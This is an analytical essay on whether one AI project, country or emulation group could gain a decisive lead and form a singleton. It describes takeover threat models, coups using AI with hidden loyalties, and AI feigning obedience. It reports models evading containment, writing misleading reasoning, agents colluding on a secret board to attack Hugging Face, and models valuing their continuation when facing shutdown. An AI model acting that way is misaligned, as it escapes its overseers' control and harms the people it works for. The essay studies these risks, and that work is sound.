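| 26 | 8,200 | 90 | 90 |

The follower is never more than three months behind. The ratio grows only because the leader speeds up first, and it stops growing when the follower speeds up too. Bostrom similarly argued that a second project could begin its takeoff before the leader finished and still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

Yudkowsky expected much faster growth than this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his forecast of a rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In one of his 2008 examples, emulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, so a lead of 50 minutes gives them almost a year of extra work. He concluded that races become less stable when a technology speeds up its own improvement.

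The advantage may not last. If software reached its limit after ten doublings, the leader would get there in week 20 and the follower in week 33. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something more durable within a few months.

The calculation also treats ability as a single quantity. If the doublings measure software efficiency, a ratio of 90 means the leader can run 90 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, though not necessarily cleverer ones. A follower with ten times as many chips would cut the ratio to 9. A project could also be far ahead in programming and have no lead in building robots.

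### Leaks, trade and secrecy

The 90-fold ratio assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but Hanson thought it would learn a lot. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he listed conditions that keep competitors close together. Leaked information lets rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make that information easier to use. Firms that buy from one another also share in one another's gains. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their benefits more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

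Yudkowsky replied that AI projects differed too much in design to have much to trade. That was reasonable in 2008, but the leading companies now train similar kinds of neural network, so an idea that works for one has a good chance of working for another.

The speed at which advances leak matters more as research speeds up. Suppose the follower makes no discoveries of its own but copies each of the leader's advances after six months. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is only twice as capable as the follower. If the doubling time falls to two weeks and copying still takes six months, the leader becomes 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as capable. If copying speeds up as much as research does, the leader remains twice as capable.

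*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes that copying stays slow. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead would equal 30 years of progress at the old pace, as would a 0.3-year lead if technology advanced 100 times as fast. According to an abstract of the post, the argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times as fast.

Leaks may slow down. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets, so rivals will have nobody to recruit as a spy. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would also leave rivals with fewer outputs to learn from.

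But small disclosures can reveal a lot to rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Forethought thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model also lets rivals train on what it writes. A company could stop selling access, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips.

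Carl Shulman replied to Hanson that governments would not leave such a project to the market. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood the situation would very probably nationalise the leading firm. A state project could keep its results secret without worrying about customers, and the police and armed forces could protect it.

Hanson accepted that a group with a sudden breakthrough might refuse to cooperate and instead pursue military superiority. But he warned that expecting such a conflict could cause it, because if each side thinks the other wants total victory, neither will share or trade, whatever the technology is like. He also thought that governments were bad at choosing which races to enter and tended to overestimate the advantage of being first.

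Yudkowsky said that with a moderately steep technology, sharing could keep projects level, while hoarding could let one pull ahead. He thought AI was steeper, so that even if projects shared everything up to some date, the next discovery might give one of them the option of taking over.

American policy in 2026 combines both attitudes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration aims for American dominance in AI. Yet the administration pursues this aim partly by exporting the technology, which gives other countries more chances to learn from it.

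### Whether a leader could do without the rest of the economy

Hanson's point about trade depends on what a project has to buy. A software project whose AI does the research supplies its own researchers, but it still has to buy chips, electricity and buildings from others.

Greenblatt and Mallen therefore ask whether a developer could build AI capable of a takeover before using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold. Such an increase would require new factories, which take years to build. It would also show the world how powerful AI had become and give suppliers some influence. For example, chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so ASML and the Dutch government could set conditions.

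Assuming AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75 percent chance that a developer could skip this stage and about a 60 percent chance that one would. They count an AI as capable of takeover if it and some set of allies would have more than a 25 percent chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. A reader objected that existing AI might qualify, because anyone guaranteed to have no competitors would have a huge advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic, so the percentages are only rough.

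### Turning ability into wealth

A project could become dominant by producing more than everyone else. In a guest section of Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a large jump was unlikely.

The leading companies are now much larger than that. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning an average of about $50 billion a year each. If a company of that size turned a 90-fold advantage in software into 90 times its revenue, it would earn $4.5 trillion a year, still less than 5 percent of the world economy.

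Forethought considers whether a whole country could outgrow the rest. The argument starts from the idea that AI and robots can do the work, so an economy can use its output to make more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, *Y*, which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where *Y₀* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose that a leading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 10 percent a year. The rest starts with 40 percent and so grows at 6.7 percent:

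| Year | Leading bloc | Everyone else | Leading bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation breaks down before year 10, when the leader's output would become infinite, but the leader could already be far ahead by then.

This works only if the leader starts with more than half of world output. If it has less, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

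Forethought finds the objection about copying more convincing. American AI would be most useful where there are factories and workers to direct, and most of those are in other countries. A German company might pay for American AI to redesign its machines, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer. Forethought thinks the government might do so to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power.

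A country that got ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might claim 90 percent of that energy too, and keep its share after other countries had caught up in technology.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings. If a company bought $1 trillion worth and could double it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, so the company would need nine years, and would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI and fend off its own government throughout. Forethought later raised its estimate of the odds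 that a company could do this, because by this stage it might have AI well beyond AGI.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, simulated a contest between two economies 4,000 times. One economy had a head start in AI of 3 to 24 months. In about half of the runs, that economy's income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years.

That share depends heavily on the inputs. One input is the rate at which a lead in technology grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma drew this rate at random from −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead reinforced itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended with a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The simulation shows how much the result depends on self-improvement, but not that dominance is likely. Even with self-improvement, the 100-fold gap took about ten years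 on average, which would give other countries plenty of warning.

### Weapons, persuasion and cyber operations

A leader might not need to outproduce the world if it had much better weapons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had prepared its defences, yet the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war.

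But the coalition had spent decades building those weapons. To get 25 years ahead within three months, an AI project would have to speed up military research 100-fold, and it would still have to manufacture and test the results. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that even a group with machines that could copy themselves would need to design weapons or surveillance systems for the machines to make, and that a one-week lead might not be enough.

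Readers of Grace's guide discussed the older example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each arrived in the Americas with a few hundred men and overthrew an empire of millions. Critics pointed out that large numbers of local people joined them and that European diseases killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between groups of people, with the AI advising one side and ending up in charge.

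Persuasion and cyber operations need fewer factories than weapons do. An AI much better than its opponents at political strategy could help a leader win supporters and exploit weak points in a constitution. One much better at breaking into computers could disable or take control of an opponent's systems. These methods work best against institutions that already depend on computers. Rivals with similar AI could use it to defend themselves.

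### Seizing a state from within

A small group wouldn't have to build an army if it could take over an existing one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why AI could make this easier. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. AI could replace them in three dangerous ways:

- A government might deploy AI that openly obeys one leader. For instance, military robots might follow the head of state's orders even when those orders were illegal.
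- The head of an AI company might have its AI build a hidden loyalty into later models, which could eventually reach the armed forces.
- A few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene. So plotters might need to control only a small part of an automated army.

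All three dangers require AI better than top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and the first two also require institutions to hand important jobs to AI. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent teams check models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

The spread of AI gives other groups the means to resist a takeover, but *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that it also reduces the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. A coup in one country would lead to a singleton only if that country already had a decisive lead or later gained one.

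### Whether people or an AI would be in control

A company or government holds a lead in AI only while its AI obeys it. In Forethought's main scenarios, people use obedient AI to seize power. Forethought points out that if the AI were only pretending to obey, the coup might succeed and the AI might later push the coup's leaders aside.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it to form a singleton. The United States, for example, had the only atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and didn't try to conquer the world. One reason an AI might act differently is its attitude to risk. Few governments would accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that cared only about its expected total of some resource might. Yudkowsky argued that if trading was worth 10 to an AI with no concern for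 people and taking over was worth 1,000, it would take over.

This argument applies to an AI that acts as a single agent with its own long-term goal, not to copies of a model that work for different owners. But several AIs could keep one another in check and still leave people powerless. Yudkowsky suggested that AIs developing at the same pace might make a bargain with one another that ignored human interests.

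Mills's sources say that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some models write misleading accounts of their reasoning. Insiders disagree about whether researchers can solve this. These reports weaken the assumption that whoever builds the strongest AI will control it, though they don't show that a model could take over.

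### How a leader could hold others back, and how they could resist

A leader who wanted to stay ahead could buy up chips, lobby for rules that hamper competitors, or sabotage their work. Rivals could do some of the same things to the leader. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, together with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that no superpower would let another make its lead in AI permanent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended the idea against critics.

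According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals if it keeps control of it, and everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to threaten sabotage in either case, and the threat alone might stop the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the methods they foresee range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and power facilities.

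The threat works only if rivals can tell in time that a project has become dangerous. They can easily see a large data centre, but a software intelligence explosion might take place inside one that has been running for years. Rivals may be too late if they wait for proof, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary training run.

Sytsma's simulation also suggests that restraining the leader works better if it starts early. Sytsma tested a policy that slows the leader's research and limits its hardware once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. When the leader's technology was improving itself, even the strong version of the policy prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12 percent of cases, compared with about 93 percent when it wasn't. Starting the policy earlier raised the figure for self-improving technology to about 25 percent. These figures depend on how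 much Sytsma assumed the policy would change each input, but it makes sense that a hardware shortage would do less to stop growth that comes from software.

Nuclear weapons would be harder for a leader to overcome than Iraq's army was. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the attacker's chance per missile rose to 99 percent, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 percent, which is still a very bad gamble. But the missiles might not fail independently, since an attack on the command system could disable many at once. Mowshowitz presumes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. If so, nuclear powers would have a reason to act before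 such AI existed.

Chip controls can either create a singleton or help prevent one. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and Forethought thinks extending those restrictions is the most likely way for a group of allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. The controls widen the gap between blocs but do little to separate the leading companies within a bloc. Since no country can make advanced chips alone, allies that contribute to production could threaten to stop if one member tried to dominate the rest.

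Governments could also restrain their own companies. Grace's guide notes that large projects are easier to monitor than small secret ones. This helps regulators, because the leading projects of 2026 are very large. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Sceptics have long expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat such rules, as *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) records. Nationalising the leading company would not end the race either, because a state would then hold the lead.

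### When several powers could last

Sytsma's model includes a simple condition for a lead to fade. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in technology and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI, with zero meaning that the two sides are equal. After the head start ends, and as long as there are enough chips,

dx/dt = −a × x + β × z

dz/dt = −b × z + ρ × x

Here *a* and *b* measure how fast each advantage shrinks by itself, for example through imitation. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. If *a* and *b* are both positive, the gaps close when

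a × b > β × ρ.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, so the follower catches up. When β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is larger, so the gap keeps growing. If self-improvement outpaces imitation, *a* becomes negative and the follower can't catch up without an outside change, such as a treaty or a trade embargo.

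A balance of power could also survive a permanent economic gap if the weaker powers could still do unacceptable damage to an attacker. They would need weapons that the leader's AI couldn't find or disable, and a way to confirm that it still couldn't. They and the leader would also have to agree on how to divide resources in space, or the first to get there might become too strong to threaten.

Coalitions have a further reason for restraint, because some of their members could be left behind next. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that nobody leaves the others behind. But the rule would do little to restrain a single country whose government could prevent a split, or allies who could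 use AI to make binding promises to one another.

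## Whether emulations would form a singleton or a competitive economy

Robin Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive first and to fill a crowded, fast-growing economy that nobody ruled. Carl Shulman thought the first project to run them cheaply might take over the world. The order of arrival matters much more if Hanson is right, because emulation would then be the safer route for anyone who fears a singleton.

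### Hanson's economy of copies

In "Emulations Go Foom", a 2008 post reprinted with the rest of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that an emulation that costs more to run than a person earns has little direct use, but exclusive rights to a cheaper one would be worth trillions of dollars. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade. When one produced a sane, cooperative emulation, investors would put large sums into its competitors.

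The first project to make an emulation would then try to cut running costs. Hanson expected the first savings, of several powers of ten, to be easy and later ones hard. A project would start selling emulations as soon as they undercut human wages in some profession, even if the sales helped rivals learn the design. The project that made the first emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make them very cheap.

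Competition would then lower wages. Suppose a copy of a good accountant earns $100 an hour and the chips to run it cost $20 an hour. Anyone with the right to make another copy gains $80 an hour by doing so, and the extra accountants lower the wage until it barely covers the chips. Hanson (2016) estimated in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once projects had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments. Most of the pay would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Humans would lose their jobs, but those with investments could live on them.

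Hanson expected this economy to double in size about every month, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. One of his reasons was that a 3D printer can already make about half of its own parts in three days. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2016, found the evidence very weak. He argued that zoning rules, scarce materials and any job that emulations did badly would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

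Very fast growth is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's belief that no project would get far ahead. He thought the leader might be up to a year in front. If its output doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000, before the next project started. Hanson could answer that a single project can't grow that fast by itself, since monthly doubling would need a whole economy of suppliers and customers. That seems right, but then his forecast of many powers depends on the leader trading with everyone else from the start.

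Even in that economy, power might become more concentrated than it is now. Hanson thought strong central rulers would be more feasible, because a ruler could think faster than the citizens and put copies of itself in the most trusted jobs. A ruler could also reassure a sceptic without revealing secrets, by having a copy of each discuss the secret inside a sealed computer that outputs only a yes or a no. But Hanson expected politics in cities and firms to revolve around shifting coalitions of clans, which would make it harder for any one clan to stay dominant.

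### Why the first project might pull away

Shulman's reply, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", contains the equation in which copied engineers make further copies cheaper to run. Once a copied engineer costs less than a hired one, the project is limited by its supply of chips rather than experts. The project can run one copy at high speed until that copy has mastered a new subject, then duplicate it.

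A government could supply the chips from its country's data centres. A private firm might raise the money secretly by having fast emulations write music, books and computer games, and selling these works through an existing company. It might also approach a few dozen billionaires and promise them a share.

Shulman expected a national project to have many millions of copies at once, but today's hardware would support far fewer. At $2 an hour for a chip, an emulation that costs as much as a $200-an-hour professional would use 100 chips. The 40 million high-end chips that forecasters expected the world to have by the end of 2026 could run 400,000 such emulations, and a project with a tenth of the chips could run 40,000. That is still several times the thousands of people Shulman imagined working on the project before it had emulations, so his argument still holds, but the project's workforce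 would grow much less than he expected.

### Hanson's answers

Hanson objected that the leader's emulations would not be cheap for the leader to use. If a copy costs $20 an hour to run and outside customers would pay $150 an hour for its work, each hour it spends on the leader's own research costs the leader $150 in lost income, the opportunity cost. A rival could hire the same copy for $150 an hour, so having invented emulations would give the leader no advantage in improving them.

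The reasoning is correct if the leader rents its best researchers to everyone, including its competitors. In Shulman's scenario, the leader refuses, so its rivals have to keep hiring people. The leader would lose a lot of income by refusing, but that might be worth it. Shulman pointed out that a firm that sold the technology would probably lose control of the design, and therefore its monopoly. Yudkowsky added that many software companies already sell a service while keeping their code private.

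James Miller, the guest who wrote about emulations costing billions, also argued that a rival expecting a profit could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would gain no financial advantage from its income. Shulman answered that lenders must trust the courts to make borrowers repay, and a firm that had gone through an intelligence explosion might be beyond any court's reach. Miller's point seems sound for chips and salaries, but a rival can't use a loan to buy a design that the leader keeps secret or to recover a lost year.

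Hanson also expected profit-seeking firms to scan people for their skill, not their loyalty. That may be true of a private market, but a government that had taken over the project could select for loyalty instead. Even a profit-seeking firm might prefer copies who would stick together, since they would be better at protecting a monopoly. But if the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, neither a firm nor a government could start with a scan of someone it trusted.

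None of these answers rules out Shulman's scenario. The first two work if the leader sells early, and the third works if the leader is a private firm.

### Whether copies of one person would stay united

Hanson's remaining objection was that copies quarrel. In the 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman explained how a group of copies might avoid this. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further its aims. A project could save a worker while she was alert and loyal, start a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. No copy would live long enough to change its mind about the group. Copies of the same saved worker could staff an entire police force or army.

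The method would also raise output, because every task would get a worker at her best. The group could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful one and delete the rest. With wages close to running costs, a small advantage in productivity would be decisive. Suppose an ordinary copy earns $10 an hour and its chips cost $10. A copy from a rival group that is 5 percent more productive would earn $10.50, so the group could profitably offer $10.40 for the same chips, and the ordinary copy could no longer afford to run.

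A superorganism might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined a first strike that would destroy the enemy, followed by retaliation that would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose hardware but could restart its members from saved versions.

Some people might volunteer for this life. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third thought a person would survive a machine that destroyed the body and built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. But a worker who accepts being replaced by her own later self may not accept being deleted for the sake of a copy that has been living separately.

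Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, so shared values are probably hard to maintain on a large scale. Ordinary contracts could achieve most of the gains that shared values would bring. For example, a worker could agree, before being copied, that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its chips. Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason why such teams should grow to cover the world.

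His best point is that resetting copies to keep them loyal throws away most of what they learn. If a thousand copies spend a year on a thousand different problems, each learns something useful, and nobody may know how to merge that knowledge into one mind. Shulman's method therefore suits guards and inspectors, whose work is much the same every day, better than the researchers the first project would need to get ahead of its competitors.

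Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" also raises a difficulty for Hanson's economy. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in one data centre. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and cheaper copies of Bob are about to take their chips. The owners may lose everything if the Alices resist. But if the Alices give up the chips without resisting, emulations must be obedient enough for someone to use them to build a singleton.

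Caplan's review made both outcomes look possible. He thought employers would copy humble workaholics, who would threaten no one. But he also calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one calendar year would be around 40 percent, because about 100 generations would pass.

Shulman's dilemma is strong, but it has a gap, because the Alices might keep a bargain about their own lives and still refuse to help one owner conquer the others. However, the tools that make workers reliable, such as loyalty tests and resets, would work as well for a dictator as for an employer. Who owned the first copies would then matter more than anything about emulation itself.

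### How long an emulation era would last

Both scenarios could end quickly if emulated researchers built software AI. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, and suggested that they could surely write a superhuman AI within a month. Salamon also said that emulation was not a stable resting point.

Hanson answered in another post on Overcoming Bias. He took it that software AI would need about three centuries at past rates. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so that makes 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway, ten would remain, and an economy that doubled monthly would get through them in ten months. Emulations running 1,000 times as fast as people would experience those months as about 800 years. The length of the era changes with the assumptions:

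| Assumption | Doublings left | Length of the era |
|---|---|---|
| Software AI is halfway there when emulations arrive | 10 | 10 months |
| The same, but studying emulated brains doubles the relative pace of AI research | 5 | 5 months |
| The same as the first row, but half of all growth comes from making more emulations | 20 | 20 months |
| Software AI is 95 percent of the way there | 1 | 1 month |

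The first three rows are Hanson's cases, and the last applies his method to a different starting point.

Some people told Hanson that the emulation era would last only moments, because a million excellent researchers, each thinking a million times as fast as a person, would finish AI almost at once. He replied that this workforce would cost as much to run as a trillion human-speed emulations, which nobody could afford until the new economy had grown enormously. He also argued that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Where people have measured it, progress seems to rise roughly with the square root of the number of researchers.

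The point about cost is better than the one about diminishing returns. An economy that doubles every month instead of every 15 years is growing 180 times as fast. With square-root returns, AI research would speed up by more than that if the number of researchers rose by a factor of more than 180², or about 32,000. Starting from the 1,000 people assumed in the objection, that would take about 32 million emulations, and Hanson's economy could probably support that many early on. Nobody knows whether the square-root rule would hold for such a large increase, but if it did, the emulation era would be shorter than he calculated.

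Software AI has also passed the halfway point, on any reasonable reading of its current abilities. Emulation could still come first if governments halted AI development for decades, but the existing models and papers would remain. Emulated researchers could start from those, so the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the first. On present chips they would think only about five times as fast as people, so ten months would give them about four years of experience instead of eight centuries. Unless the halt continued, software AI would soon follow, and whoever had used the emulations best would have a head start in developing it.

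### The two routes compared

Several differences between emulations and software AI affect how easily one group could take control:

| | Emulation | Software AI | Easier route to a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | About 20,000 chips for each early copy | About 8 to 16 chips for each copy of a leading model | Software AI |
| Unity of aims | Copies start with one person's aims, then drift | Copies start with the same training, then take orders from different users | Perhaps emulation |
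| Speed | Up to about 5 times human speed | About 20 times human speed in Dean's forecast for 2027 | Software AI |
| Improvement | Hard, because nobody designed the brain | Developers can edit and retrain the model | Software AI |
| Concealment | The first scan needs thousands of microscopes and workers | An existing data centre may be enough | Software AI |

The advantage in concealment would shrink after the first scan, because an emulation is then a file that its owners can improve in secret. The advantages in copying and improvement would probably last. Unity could still matter more than these advantages, because a ruler with a million capable workers has little power if they won't act together.

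### Whether copies of one model share aims

Shulman (2010) extended the superorganism argument to AI in a seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Companies run many copies of the same model with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the copies might seem to be a superorganism already.

An incident in July 2026 made the question urgent. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves into a hierarchy. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent that was running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor, and some sacrificed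 themselves for the group.

Identical weights can't be the whole explanation, because more than one model took part. Redwood Research, which helped investigate, attributed about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even among exact copies, self-sacrifice could have several causes. An agent might care about the group, or it might help others only because they happen to want the same result. Only an agent that cared about the group would keep helping if their interests diverged.

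Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would be shut down if it ran out. Each model then chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so when the other model was called a "fork" and otherwise described identically. It also valued credits for a model with similar goals as highly as its own, even when that model had different weights.

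Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every model, related or not. It favoured its own copies mainly when the researchers told it they would run the test many times and score it on average credits. Perrault and Wilder warn that present models don't have firm dispositions here and that a different framing can change their behaviour a great deal. But the results show that sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

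Training can change what a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) asked five models whether an identical system running elsewhere was them. Before any further training, fewer than 1 percent of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" referred to. When "I" referred to the weights, 70 percent of answers were yes, and when "I" referred to a single running process, none were. Among the versions that identified with their weights, approval of being replaced by an identical copy also rose from 47 to 74 percent.

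The dialogues contained no wishes or plans, yet they changed what the models chose. A company that wanted copies of its AI to act as one could probably train them to, while an emulation project would have to find a suitable person and hope that the copies stayed loyal. Copies of a software AI may therefore be as unified as copies of an emulation. Unity could also arise by accident. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that models with a shared training history might have similar unintended goals and find it easier to coordinate in secret.

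A would-be ruler who relied on a million copies of one loyal officer would be vulnerable to their shared weaknesses. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built on one model may share its blind spots, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Similarly, a trick that fools one copy of the officer may fool them all.

### If emulations came second

Hanson argued that emulations would matter even if they arrived after capable software. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, he reasoned that software has been taking jobs from people partly because chips keep improving and brains don't. Emulations would run on the same chips, so they could win back many of those jobs. He gave his book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide to the period, and thought it would be relevant even if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income.

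Current cost estimates weaken Hanson's case. Even if he is right that engineers could easily make emulations a thousand times cheaper, the price would fall from $40,000 an hour to $40. An emulation would then cost less than a senior professional, but a copy of a leading AI model costs only $16 to $32 an hour to run, and that cost is falling fast. Emulations could compete only at work where AI was still much worse than a person, or where a customer wanted a human mind.

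Checking compliance with a treaty might be one such job. A hundred of Shulman's emulated inspectors would need about two million chips, or 5 percent of the world's supply. Human inspectors would be far cheaper, but nobody could erase their memories of the inspection before they went home.
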